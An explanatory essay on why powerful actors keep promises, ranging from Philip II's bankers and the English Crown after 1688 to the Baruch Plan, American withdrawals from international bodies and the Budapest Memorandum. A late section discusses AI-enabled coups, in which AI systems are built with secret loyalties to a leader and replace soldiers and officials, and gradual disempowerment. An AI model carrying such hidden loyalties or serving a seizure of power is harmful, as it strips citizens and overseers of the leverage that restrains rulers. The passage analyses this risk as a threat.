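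The theorem predicts little because it allows many stable outcomes. Regular repayment can be stable, as can repayment with a large cut every twenty years, or no lending at all because everybody expects default. Future dealings make cooperation possible, but something else, such as the habits of the Genoese bankers, has to determine which arrangement people expect.

### A known last round

Suppose instead that the king and his bankers know the hundredth loan will be the last. When it fell due, he would have no future loans to protect, so he would keep the money. The bankers expect this and refuse to make the hundredth loan. But then he would have no future loans to protect when the ninety-ninth fell due either, so he would default on that one, and they refuse to make it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier loan, so the bankers never lend.

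This is called unravelling, and it depends on a few conditions. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the players cannot reason backwards from it, and the chance of an ending only lowers δ. Unravelling can also fail when the last round has more than one stable outcome, because the players can punish an earlier betrayal by moving to the worse one, as in Myerson's two-round example. And if there is even a small chance that the other player always returns good for good, a calculating player may cooperate until near the end to avoid losing that goodwill.

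Even an endless relationship doesn't guarantee that a promise will be kept, because the later rounds also have to be worth enough to justify keeping it. If their value shrinks over time, the promise can fail much as it does before a known last round.

### Saving instead of repaying

So far, we have assumed that the king has nowhere else to turn in a bad year once his lenders have left. In *Sovereign Debt*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published the next year, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) considered what happens when a borrower can save. Writing about poor countries that had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, they proved that if such a country can hold assets abroad after a default, its wish to keep a good reputation with lenders is not enough to support any debt.

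Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a country owes 105, the most its lenders ever allow. This year is good, and the country is due to repay 25. That would leave a debt of 80, which would grow to 84 with interest by next year. Next year is bad, so the country would borrow 16, bringing the debt to 100. A year later, interest would bring it back to 105.

If the country defaults instead, it can spend 5 of the 25 it was going to repay and deposit the other 20 in a foreign bank. By the bad year the deposit has grown to 21. The country withdraws this, which is 5 more than the 16 it would have borrowed, so it is 5 better off in each of the two years. At the start of the third year it has no savings left, but it can do the same again with the next payment it would have made.

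Actual incomes are less predictable, so the country in the proof buys insurance instead of making a plain deposit. It pays in advance for a contract that pays out more in the years when it would have borrowed more.

1. Let W be the market value of all the country's present and future income, and D its debt, meaning the expected present value of everything it will repay. D can never be larger than W, so there is some smallest fraction k for which the debt never exceeds kW.
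2. Wait until the debt is close to that limit. Stop repaying, and use the payment then due to buy the first insurance contract.
3. Choose each contract so that it pays out kW − D the following year, where D is what the country would have owed by then if it had not defaulted. This is never negative, so the insurer never has to trust the country to pay later.
4. In the first year the insurance costs no more than the payment the country would have made to its lenders. In every later year the country pays k times that year's income less than it would have paid them.
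5. The country therefore gains by defaulting unless k is zero, and if k is zero there is no debt.

A lender who understands this will not make the first loan. Setting a lower debt limit would not help, because the same argument applies at any limit above zero.

The proof uses only money that the country would otherwise have sent to its lenders, so it holds no matter how patient the country is. In the formula for self-enforcing agreements, v was how much more the country gains by continuing to deal with its lenders than by doing without them. If the country can insure itself just as well elsewhere, v is zero.

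Bulow and Rogoff conclude that countries repay because creditors can punish them directly, by obstructing their trade or seizing their assets abroad. Their second theorem shows that such creditors will lend no more than the present value of the harm they could do, and that a good repayment record does not raise this limit. Creditors with that power could also seize the savings that make default attractive.

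### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the country is small, that foreign investors compete for its business, and that the banks and insurers it uses after a default will keep their promises because their own countries' courts make them. It also assumes that investors can see what the country does and that the country can buy insurance that closely matches its risks. Philip's situation differed in several ways.

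Philip could not rely on banks to return his savings. In 1567 Tomás de Marín failed to repay 300,000 ducats that the king had deposited with him in Milan. Another banker, Nicolao de Grimaldo, then lent the king the same amount on condition that he drop the case. A king who had just defaulted on the Genoese would have been foolish to leave his money with them, and suing across borders was slow. Because nobody could force the bankers to keep their promises either, the king had no safe alternative to borrowing, which helped his lenders.

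There was little competition among his lenders either. The Genoese also dominated the market for his long-term bonds, so he could hardly avoid them by selling more of those bonds. Bulow and Rogoff accept that their result may fail without competition, but they say a country would then repay only as much as it would cost to move its business elsewhere, and they expect that cost to be small for most countries. For Philip it was large, because no other group could supply so much money so quickly.

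A default might also damage a country's reputation outside the credit market. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe developed this reply in 1995. Bulow and Rogoff had already considered a version in which default sets off a trade war, and answered that the country could then borrow only up to the cost of the trade war. This seems right, but it means that a promise to bankers can depend on what merchants or allies would do if the promiser broke it.

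### When the promiser stops needing its partners

A coalition of bankers could leave Philip short of money in the middle of a war, so he was not the strongest actor in the sense this argument needs, even though he could defeat most of his enemies in battle. If his dealings with the bankers were worth 5 to him each year and he could get 3 without them, his v would be 2, as in the first row of the table. If a new silver mine then raised what he could get without them to 4, his v would fall to 1 and he would stop repaying, even though he was as honest and patient as before and his bankers had done nothing wrong.

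The king may default even before the mine opens. Suppose he still needs the bankers, but everyone knows that in three years he will need no lenders. With δ at 0.9, the remaining years are worth at most 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 to him, or about 4.9 in all. He would gain 10 by defaulting, so he defaults now, as he would in a last round, even if the relationship has no official end.

*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith against his interest "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist." Philip's reasons lasted because his wars and uncertain silver supply meant he kept needing loans. Lenders to the English Crown after 1688 could also rely on subjects who were able to act together. A sudden change in power between states can end an agreement just as the mine can. A banker who hears about the mine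 before it opens has good reason to refuse the next loan, even if the king still needs the money and sincerely intends to repay it.

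## The English Crown after 1688: subjects who can act together as enforcers

In January 1672 Charles II of England, short of money and about to go to war with the Dutch, stopped repaying the bankers who had lent to his Exchequer. This Stop of the Exchequer covered more than a million pounds of debt. Like Philip II, he converted his creditors' short-term loans into long-term ones, but much of the interest on the new loans was still unpaid in 1688. Expecting to need loans again was not enough to make Charles pay.

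North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, blame war for such broken promises. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about whether he can borrow next year, so his discount factor falls just when he most wants money. They argue that England addressed this after 1688 by giving others the power to stop the king from breaking his word.

The earlier Stuart kings had often broken their promises. In 1617 James I borrowed about £96,000 for one year, and the lenders had to wait until 1628 for repayment. Many of them had lent under threat. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety. A judge who ruled against the king could lose his post, and the king could take a dispute to the Star Chamber, a royal court that could overturn judgments against him.

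Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, but the monarchy returned in 1660. In the 1680s the Crown tried to control Parliament by issuing new charters to the towns that elected its members. In the mid-1680s the rechartered towns elected 104 members, only one of them from the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. James II then turned on the Tories, who had supported him. Members of both parties joined against him in 1688, and he fled after his son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with a Dutch army.

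William and his wife Mary took the throne on Parliament's terms. Only Parliament could grant new taxes, and it soon gained the right to check how the Crown spent the money. Judges kept their posts as long as they behaved well. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed.

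North and Weingast give two reasons why William kept to these terms. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, and the Declaration of Rights described the conduct for which another king might be dethroned. Parliament also granted William enough tax to fight France, so he had less need to take money by other means. They add that the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

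Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, objects that the settlement only moved the problem Hobbes described from the king to Parliament. The king could no longer release himself from a promise, but Parliament could, because it can repeal any law it makes. Law thought, for example, that Parliament could never make membership of the European Union permanent, and Britain left in 2020. North and Weingast argue, however, that Parliament was too divided to behave like a Stuart king. Anyone who wanted to rob the Crown's creditors needed the agreement of the Crown and both Houses and had to get past independent courts. The Whigs who led Parliament also drew their support from commerce.

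### What lenders thought of the new promise

North and Weingast's main evidence comes from the market for government debt.

| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on a government loan of about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 6% to 30%, short loans only |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% (1697) |
| 1710 | 21.4 | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

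In nine years the English government's debt rose from 2% or 3% of national output to about 40%. Borrowing so much more usually means paying a higher interest rate, but the government eventually paid a lower one, and North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to think it much less likely to default.

The table also shows how long this took. The first large long-term loan carried 14% interest, while the Dutch government had been borrowing at 4%, and the English rate took almost forty years to reach 3%. In a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium on British debt (the extra interest lenders charge for the chance of not being repaid) stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. For much of the eighteenth century, wars and political instability moved the rate up and down.

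Other critics doubt that 1688 was the turning point. *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* reports that Gregory Clark found in 1996 no break in interest rates after the revolution, which suggests that property had been secure long before it. That is hard to reconcile with the royal default of 1672, though the Stuarts may have defaulted on their bankers and left most landowners alone. David Stasavage accepts that rates were lower on average after 1688 but finds that they stayed volatile for decades, partly because control of Parliament shifted between the parties. In his account, the rise of the Whig party gave the government's creditors more political influence.

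These objections weaken the claim that a constitution made the Crown trustworthy overnight more than the claim that its subjects could restrain it. James II was living in France with the support of Louis XIV, and a restored Stuart king might refuse to repay money borrowed to keep him out. Lenders who thought the settlement worked but might not last would therefore have charged a high rate. Stasavage's finding is a bigger problem for North and Weingast. If the rate depended on which party controlled Parliament, lenders were relying at least partly on political allies who could lose an election.

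The amount of borrowing is harder to dismiss than the interest rate, since lenders who expected another Stop of the Exchequer would hardly have let the debt grow almost seventeenfold. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) still defends 1688 as a real break but credits different reforms from the ones North and Weingast chose. Law also cites a study by Daniel Klerman and Paul Mahoney suggesting that eighteenth-century laws making judges more independent did reduce the government's borrowing costs.

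### A constitution with nobody above it

Some later theorists reply to Hobbes that his endless series of judges above judges can stop with the subjects themselves. Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution is less like a contract than like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A contract needs an enforcer because each party may gain by cheating, but a driver keeps to the right without being forced because he gains nothing by being the only one on the left. Peter Ordeshook developed a similar view in *Constitutional Stability* (1992).

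Myerson explains how subjects acting together can restrain a king. A king has power because people recognize him as king, and each person wants to recognize whoever everyone else recognizes, since obeying the wrong claimant is dangerous. If people recognize him only while he keeps certain rules, he may lose the throne by breaking them. This can work even if nobody is stronger than the king, as long as people know which rules count and expect each other to stop obeying at the same point.

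The same applies to the people who carry out a ruler's orders. To imprison his critics, he relies on police officers and clerks, and a clerk who refuses alone may lose his job. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can help such officials coordinate. When everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, each official has more reason to expect the others to refuse too. On this account, publicizing a law can increase compliance with it.

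The comparison with driving is incomplete because all drivers want to avoid a crash, whereas a ruler can arrange for some of his subjects to profit when he robs the others.

### Robbing one group and paying the other

Weingast (1997) modeled this difficulty as a game in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, and Weingast (2005) returned to it in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, with England's revolution as a main example. In the game, a ruler faces two groups of citizens. He can leave them alone, rob both, or rob one and share the proceeds with the other. Each group then decides whether to resist, and resistance succeeds only if both do.

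In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) used a version in which the ruler takes 6 from a group he robs but keeps only 3, because half of what he takes is destroyed. He can give 1 of the 3 to the other group to buy its support. The table also assumes that each group that resists loses 1 and that a defeated ruler loses 6. It shows how much each party gains or loses compared with what they would have had if the ruler had left everyone alone.

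| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs both, and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He robs both, and only A resists | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| He robs both, and both resist | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| He robs A and pays B, and neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He robs A and pays B, and only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| He robs A and pays B, and both resist | −6 | −1 | −1 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each group's best choice depends on what the other does. If B resists, A loses 1 by joining in and 6 by staying quiet, so it joins. If B stays quiet, A loses 7 by resisting and 6 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet. Joint resistance and joint silence are both stable, and a ruler who expects his subjects to stay quiet will rob both groups.

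If the ruler robs only A, B gains 1 by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping A defeat him. B therefore does nothing, whether or not A resists. A can see this and submits. The ruler gains less than he would from robbing both, but he no longer has to worry about joint resistance, and A can do nothing about it in a single round.

The English Crown did much the same when it took the Whigs' seats in Parliament while the Tories supported it. In the terms of the game, James II's mistake was to begin robbing his allies too. That moved him from the lower half of the table to the upper half, where the two parties had a common reason to resist. He also lost to a foreign army, so the English case is not purely one of subjects enforcing a promise by themselves.

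In a game with many rounds, B may help A because it fears being robbed next. Both groups could follow a rule of resisting together whenever the ruler robs either of them, and of abandoning any group that fails to help. When he robs A, B then gives up 2 by resisting, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. If it stays quiet instead, A will not help it later, and he can take 6 from B in every later round. By the condition used for Philip's loans, B resists if

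2 ≤ 6δ/(1−δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one quarter. B does not need much patience, but it does need to believe that the ruler will turn on it. If he can persuade B that it will always be his favourite, B gains 1 in each round by staying quiet and has no selfish reason to help A at any value of δ.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as robbery. A tax that A calls theft may look to B like an ordinary tax, and B will not take risks over a doubtful case. Weingast argues that a constitution can settle such questions in advance. The Declaration of Rights listed James II's offences, such as raising money without Parliament's consent, so that Whigs and Tories could recognize the next offence and expect each other to recognize it.

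Cason and Mui tested the game in a laboratory and found that repetition alone gave subjects limited protection. When the same people played many rounds instead of one, players in the ruler's role were less likely to rob one subject and pay the other, but they still did so at least half the time. They also used the repeated rounds to deter resistance. A subject who was paid but resisted the robbery anyway was likely to become the next victim, which discouraged others from resisting. When the experimenters hid which subject had resisted, the paid subjects resisted more often.

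Letting the subjects privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist helped them coordinate more than the record of what subjects had done before. The signals were not binding, and a purely selfish beneficiary would have had no reason to keep his word. But some people dislike seeing others robbed and will pay to stop it, and the signals let them learn that others felt the same way.

### A leader who makes himself removable

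So far, subjects who can act together have only made the ruler worse off. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows why an ambitious leader might want to face such subjects. To win power, he needs captains who will fight for him now in return for rewards later. Once he has won, he doesn't need them until a challenger appears, so he is tempted to keep all the revenue for himself. The captains can foresee this, and they won't join a leader they expect to cheat them.

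In Myerson's example, the ruler of an island has a revenue of 90 a year. A challenger arrives about once every five years, money loses 5% of its value for each year it is delayed, and the danger and effort of each battle are as bad for a captain as losing 5. Every rival has 30 captains, so a leader with 30 of his own has an even chance of winning. He has to offer each captain 2.5 a year. That income is worth 10 if it lasts until the next challenger arrives, so an even chance of receiving it is worth 5, just enough to make up for the danger and effort of fighting. The ruler pays his captains 75 a year and keeps 15.

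| After winning, the leader | Value to him |
|---|---|
| pays his captains | 100 |
| cheats them, and they desert him when the next challenger arrives | 360 |
| cheats them, and they can depose him at once | 0 |

If the captains can only refuse to fight next time, cheating them is worth 360 to the leader and honesty is worth 100. He would cheat them, so none of them would have joined him and he would never have won. If they meet regularly, hear one another's complaints and can bring him down as soon as he cheats any of them, he pays them. His prospects just before the first battle are then worth 50, a 50% chance of 100, instead of nothing. Myerson calls such a gathering a strong court, and in this model the leader becomes powerful by giving his supporters this means of removing him.

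If captains can only threaten to desert, their threat gets weaker as challengers become rarer, because a leader who cheats can keep the revenue for longer. A strong court doesn't have this weakness, since it can start a challenge itself. But it needs captains who talk to one another and whom the leader cannot easily replace. Myerson observes that a leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them.

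Myerson also discusses rulers who escaped the control of their courts. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own supporters and spread so much suspicion that nobody could organize against them. He treats such tyrants as exceptions, because people who knew what was coming would not have helped them to power. This is true in the model, but the people who helped Stalin did not know what was coming, and he ruled for decades.

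Even a strong court protects only its members. The leader can rob outsiders unless his supporters see that as a warning about how he might treat them. Myerson thinks they can come to see it that way when a leader has repeatedly sworn to obey a constitution, since breaking it then alarms the people who trusted him. He also thinks military competition has often extended protection to more people, because states that needed larger armies had to give political rights to people who would not otherwise have fought for them.

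### If machines replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers

In all of these models, people can restrain a ruler only while he needs something from them, such as taxes, labour or military service. People must also notice when he breaks a rule and expect one another to act when he does. Advanced AI could affect all three conditions, but the ruler's need for his subjects would be the hardest to restore, because even subjects who agree perfectly about when to resist must still be able to hurt him.

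North and Weingast note that medieval kings generally had reasons to pay their debts and mostly did, but that several turned against their lenders when a larger source of money became available. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

We can adjust Weingast's game to show what happens as the subjects' power declines. Suppose joint resistance now succeeds only some of the time, instead of always, because the ruler has machines that can police a city or keep a power station running during a strike. If resistance fails, each group loses 7 in total, 6 taken by the ruler and 1 from resisting.

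| Chance that joint resistance succeeds | Ruler's result if he robs both | Each group's result if both resist | Each group's result if it submits | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | −6 | −1 | −6 | He leaves them alone |
| 2 in 3 | −2 | −3 | −6 | He leaves them alone |
| 1 in 3 | +2 | −5 | −6 | He robs them and they fight |
| 1 in 10 | +6 | −6.4 | −6 | He robs them and they submit |

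The ruler gains by robbing the groups once their chance of resisting successfully falls below a half, but they still do better to resist until it falls below one in six. Between those two points, he breaks his promise to leave them alone and they fight back, so there is civil conflict. The groups' shared understanding of when to resist is the same in every row of the table.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the sudden version of this problem. So far, anyone who seizes power by force has needed many people to follow his orders, and some of them might refuse or warn others. The report argues that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, and that the leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their systems. In Myerson's terms, such a leader would no longer have to recruit captains, so he would gain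 nothing by making himself removable. In the island example, an equally strong force of machines would be cheaper than the captains if it cost less than 75 a year.

His court might shrink but not disappear. If three engineers could still shut the machines down, he would have to keep his promises to them. They could make him pay them well, but would have little reason to risk their positions over how he treated everyone else.

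Subjects can lose their hold over a government without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, even if elections continued and everyone obeyed the law. In Weingast's terms, this may be harder to resist than a coup because there is no obvious offence. If the tax base shifts a little each year from wages to data centres, citizens have no clear moment to refuse to obey, as they do when a king takes their bullion from the Tower.

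AI might also help citizens discover abuses and organize against them by making it cheaper to translate and analyze public records. Cason and Mui's experiments with signals suggest that even simple communication can matter. But their subjects resisted more when the ruler could not tell who had opposed him, and a government that could read every message would usually be able to tell.

### What such a ruler would still need

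A machine army depends on people too. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories that rely on specialized equipment from several countries. Workers or foreign suppliers could weaken the army by refusing to cooperate, much as the Genoese could leave Philip short of money. This is probably the best reason to think that popular leverage will not vanish as soon as AI can do most jobs. But a strike would have less effect at first, because installed chips would keep working, and the leverage might not last, because machines might eventually run the factories as well.

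Rival holders of AI could also restrain a ruler. If several companies, government agencies or other states had systems about as capable as his, he would face frequent challengers and would still need allies who trusted him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers, which would make it harder for one person to control everything. But a ruler who wanted to rob the public could offer the providers a share of what he took, as he could with group B in Weingast's game.

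Citizens could demand protection now, while the government still needs their taxes and soldiers and so has reason to agree. But they would have to ask what will make the government keep its word once the machines are ready, just as a banker would ask a king who has found a new silver mine. By then, a written guarantee would be worth little unless it had left someone other than the ruler in control of some of the machines, or of something the machines need.

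## The United States after 1945: rules accepted by the strongest state

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest.

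In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told UN delegates that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for any state that made bombs illegally or seized a plant belonging to the proposed international atomic authority. The UN Charter let any of five great powers veto such a penalty, and he wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters.

Most of the plan came from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a government committee and its advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had finished in March. The report proposed enforcing the rules by having the authority spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its own soil, the others would be warned and could take over those on theirs. Baruch thought a country might need 12 months to make a bomb after such a seizure, or less if it had prepared in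 secret. Nobody would need to be stronger than everyone else for this to work. But the plants had to be spread around first, and in 1946 the ones that made American bombs were all in the United States.

### Who would disarm first

Baruch wanted the controls and penalties to be working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. The authority's first big job would be to find and control the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its territory and control its atomic work while the United States still had its bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." The report was public, so Soviet officials could read this too.

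Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority, inspections and penalties | Sign a treaty banning the bomb |
| When the American bombs go | Once the controls are working | Within three months |
| How others check | The authority runs or inspects all atomic work | States discuss this after the ban |
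| Veto over penalties | Removed | Kept |
| Who is exposed if the other side cheats | The Soviet Union | The United States |

President Truman would not accept the sequence Gromyko had proposed. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, quotes him refusing to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm against the United States.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, tried to describe how the American offer looked from Moscow. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) reminded the president that the United States was still making bombs, testing them at Bikini, and seeking air bases "spread over half the globe". He asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb, and recommended a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", so that each side would know when its turn came. Truman later asked him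 to resign.

A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a way of keeping the American monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a Soviet diplomat privately telling one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. The aide decided that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspections.

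Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy "overdetermined" and find that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

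Even with its atomic monopoly, the United States was not fully dominant. Wallace warned that if the United States destroyed Soviet cities, the Red Army would occupy continental Europe. Fear of that army was one reason Washington wanted to keep its bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that other countries would profoundly change the situation within five to twenty years, so it proposed trading away an advantage that would not last. A country with a permanent monopoly and nothing to fear from the Red Army would have had much less reason to make such an offer.

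### Ikenberry's case for strategic restraint

The United States did accept limits on its power in other areas, such as promising to help defend its allies through NATO and agreeing to limits on its tariffs. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains why in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the one after the Cold War. The winner of a major war can dominate the other states, go home, or try to build an order that will outlast its lead. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they will join the order only if the winner limits its own freedom to do either. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

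He describes several ways to make restraint believable. A democracy can let foreigners watch it make decisions and lobby the people who make them. It can give allies a regular say through joint councils and military commands. It can also commit itself through treaties and shared institutions, which become harder to abandon as governments and companies organize their affairs around them. The state can still leave, but these measures mean it would lose more by doing so.

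The winner has a reason to accept restraint because its lead will shrink. Suppose it could get 10 a year by bullying the others while its lead lasts, but only 2 a year afterwards, because nobody would then help a former bully. Under agreed rules it gets 7 every year. If the lead lasts 10 of the next 30 years, bullying brings in 140 in total and the rules bring in 210, so it accepts the rules. If it expects the lead to last 25 years, bullying brings in 260. With these numbers, it prefers bullying whenever it expects to stay ahead for more than about 19 years. The argument for restraint is therefore weakest for a state that expects a long lead, for example in AI, even though that state most needs restraining.

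Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) bound the United States. He argues that an institution cannot keep a hegemon, a state that dominates the others, from leaving. NATO has no army that could make the United States stay, and its treaty lets any member leave after a year's notice.

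Sceptics argue that American restraint during the Cold War came mostly from the need for allies against the Soviet Union. Glaser (2019) similarly objects that the idea of a "liberal international order" concentrates on how members treat one another and neglects the states outside. But NATO survived the Soviet collapse in 1991. This is Ikenberry's main answer, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, to the sceptics, who had expected such alliances to decline once the common enemy was gone. NATO's survival is good evidence against the claim that only the Soviet threat held the alliance together. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an American government wanted to leave, because none of the governments of the 1990s did.

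### Keeping the rules and leaving them

*Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter by Ikenberry, credits the American-led order with fifty years of growth and with turning West Germany and Japan from enemies into partners. The United States broke some large promises in that time. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold at the agreed price of $35 an ounce. Those governments went on using dollars because they had nothing as good to switch to.

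The United States has kept some of its promises under pressure. President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO's judges ruled against them the next year. The European Union then prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, a state Bush needed for re-election. He withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003. Hobbes argued that people keep their promises when they fear punishment for breaking them, and in this case the threat of punishment worked on the most powerful state in the world.

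The United States later disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, which had ruled against Bush. Every member must agree before a judge can join the body, and each appeal needs three judges. Successive American administrations complained that the judges were inventing obligations that no government had accepted. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that can't meet, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this itself in 2023, after losing cases over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Because every member could veto appointments, the strongest member could stop the Appellate Body from working without leaving the WTO.

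The United States began leaving international commitments more openly in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO), and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's 1992 climate treaty. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave, provided the country gave a year's notice and paid everything it owed. The government gave the notice but left about $260 million unpaid, and the WHO had no way to collect it.

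In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on almost all imports, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. The tariffs broke limits the United States had accepted in the WTO, but a ruling against them would have had little effect because the WTO had no working appeals body. Trump changed course under pressure from outside the WTO.

| What the United States did | Who made it costly | What happened |
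|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs, 2002 | The European Union, after a WTO ruling | Bush withdrew them |
| Blocking the appeals judges, from 2017 | Nobody, at least directly | The body stopped hearing appeals |
| Higher tariffs on most countries, April 2025 | Investors who sold American government bonds | Trump suspended them within days |
| Tariffs of up to 145% on China, April 2025 | China, with its own tariffs and limits on rare-earth exports | Both sides cut their tariffs in May |
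| Tariffs under an emergency-powers law, 2025 | American importers, who sued | The Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 |
| Leaving the WHO | Nobody, at least directly | The United States left with dues unpaid |

The bond investors resemble Philip II's bankers, except that they didn't have to organize. Each sold for his own reasons, and their combined sales raised the interest rate for a government that borrows constantly. China could retaliate because American factories needed its rare-earth magnets. The importers could turn to a court that the president still obeyed, but the judges were enforcing limits Congress had set on his power rather than a promise to foreigners. The president replaced some of the lost tariffs under another law within days, and Congress could lawfully have imposed all of them.

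America's allies did less, although the European Union, Japan and South Korea together trade enough to have hurt the United States badly. Each made its own deal instead, accepting a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States, probably partly because they all rely on American military protection. Ikenberry expected alliances to make American power less threatening to the weaker members, but an alliance also gives those members something to lose if they resist.

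Some disadvantages of leaving are slow to appear and hard to measure. The United States no longer has a vote on how the WHO responds to a pandemic. The European Union, China, Canada and others have set up their own arrangement for hearing trade appeals, and the United States has no part in it. Ikenberry, in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, accepts that the order is in crisis but expects it to last, and the trade arrangement is some evidence that it will. Other states may keep the rules because they benefit from them, but that is a better reason to think the order will last than to think it can bind its strongest member.

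Congress has tried to make it harder for a president to leave NATO. Since December 2023, American law has required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. But the law can't make a president fight for an ally, and the NATO treaty itself requires each member to take only the action "it deems necessary" when another is attacked.

### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals on its soil, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In Budapest in December 1994, Ukraine joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in return. The text, published by the UN as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six short paragraphs. The three powers:

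1. promise to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
2. promise not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
3. promise not to use economic pressure to control it;
4. promise to ask the Security Council to help if Ukraine faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. promise not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joins a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies;
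6. agree, together with Ukraine, to consult if a question arises about any of this.

The memorandum provides for no penalty or court, and it doesn't require anyone to defend Ukraine. The English title uses "assurances", a weaker word than "guarantees", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles use *garantii*, the ordinary word for guarantees, and all three versions are equally valid. Even the promise to go to the Security Council was weak, because Russia could veto any action by the council.

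Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, and American and British ministers met Ukraine's in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister refused to join them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea that March. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October, almost twenty years after signing it. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country and vetoed another resolution the next day.

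The United States, Britain and their allies then sent weapons and froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. This penalty was severe, but the memorandum had not promised it. The response to the seizure of Crimea had been fairly mild, so Putin had some reason to expect another mild one, and the severe penalty came only after he had invaded.

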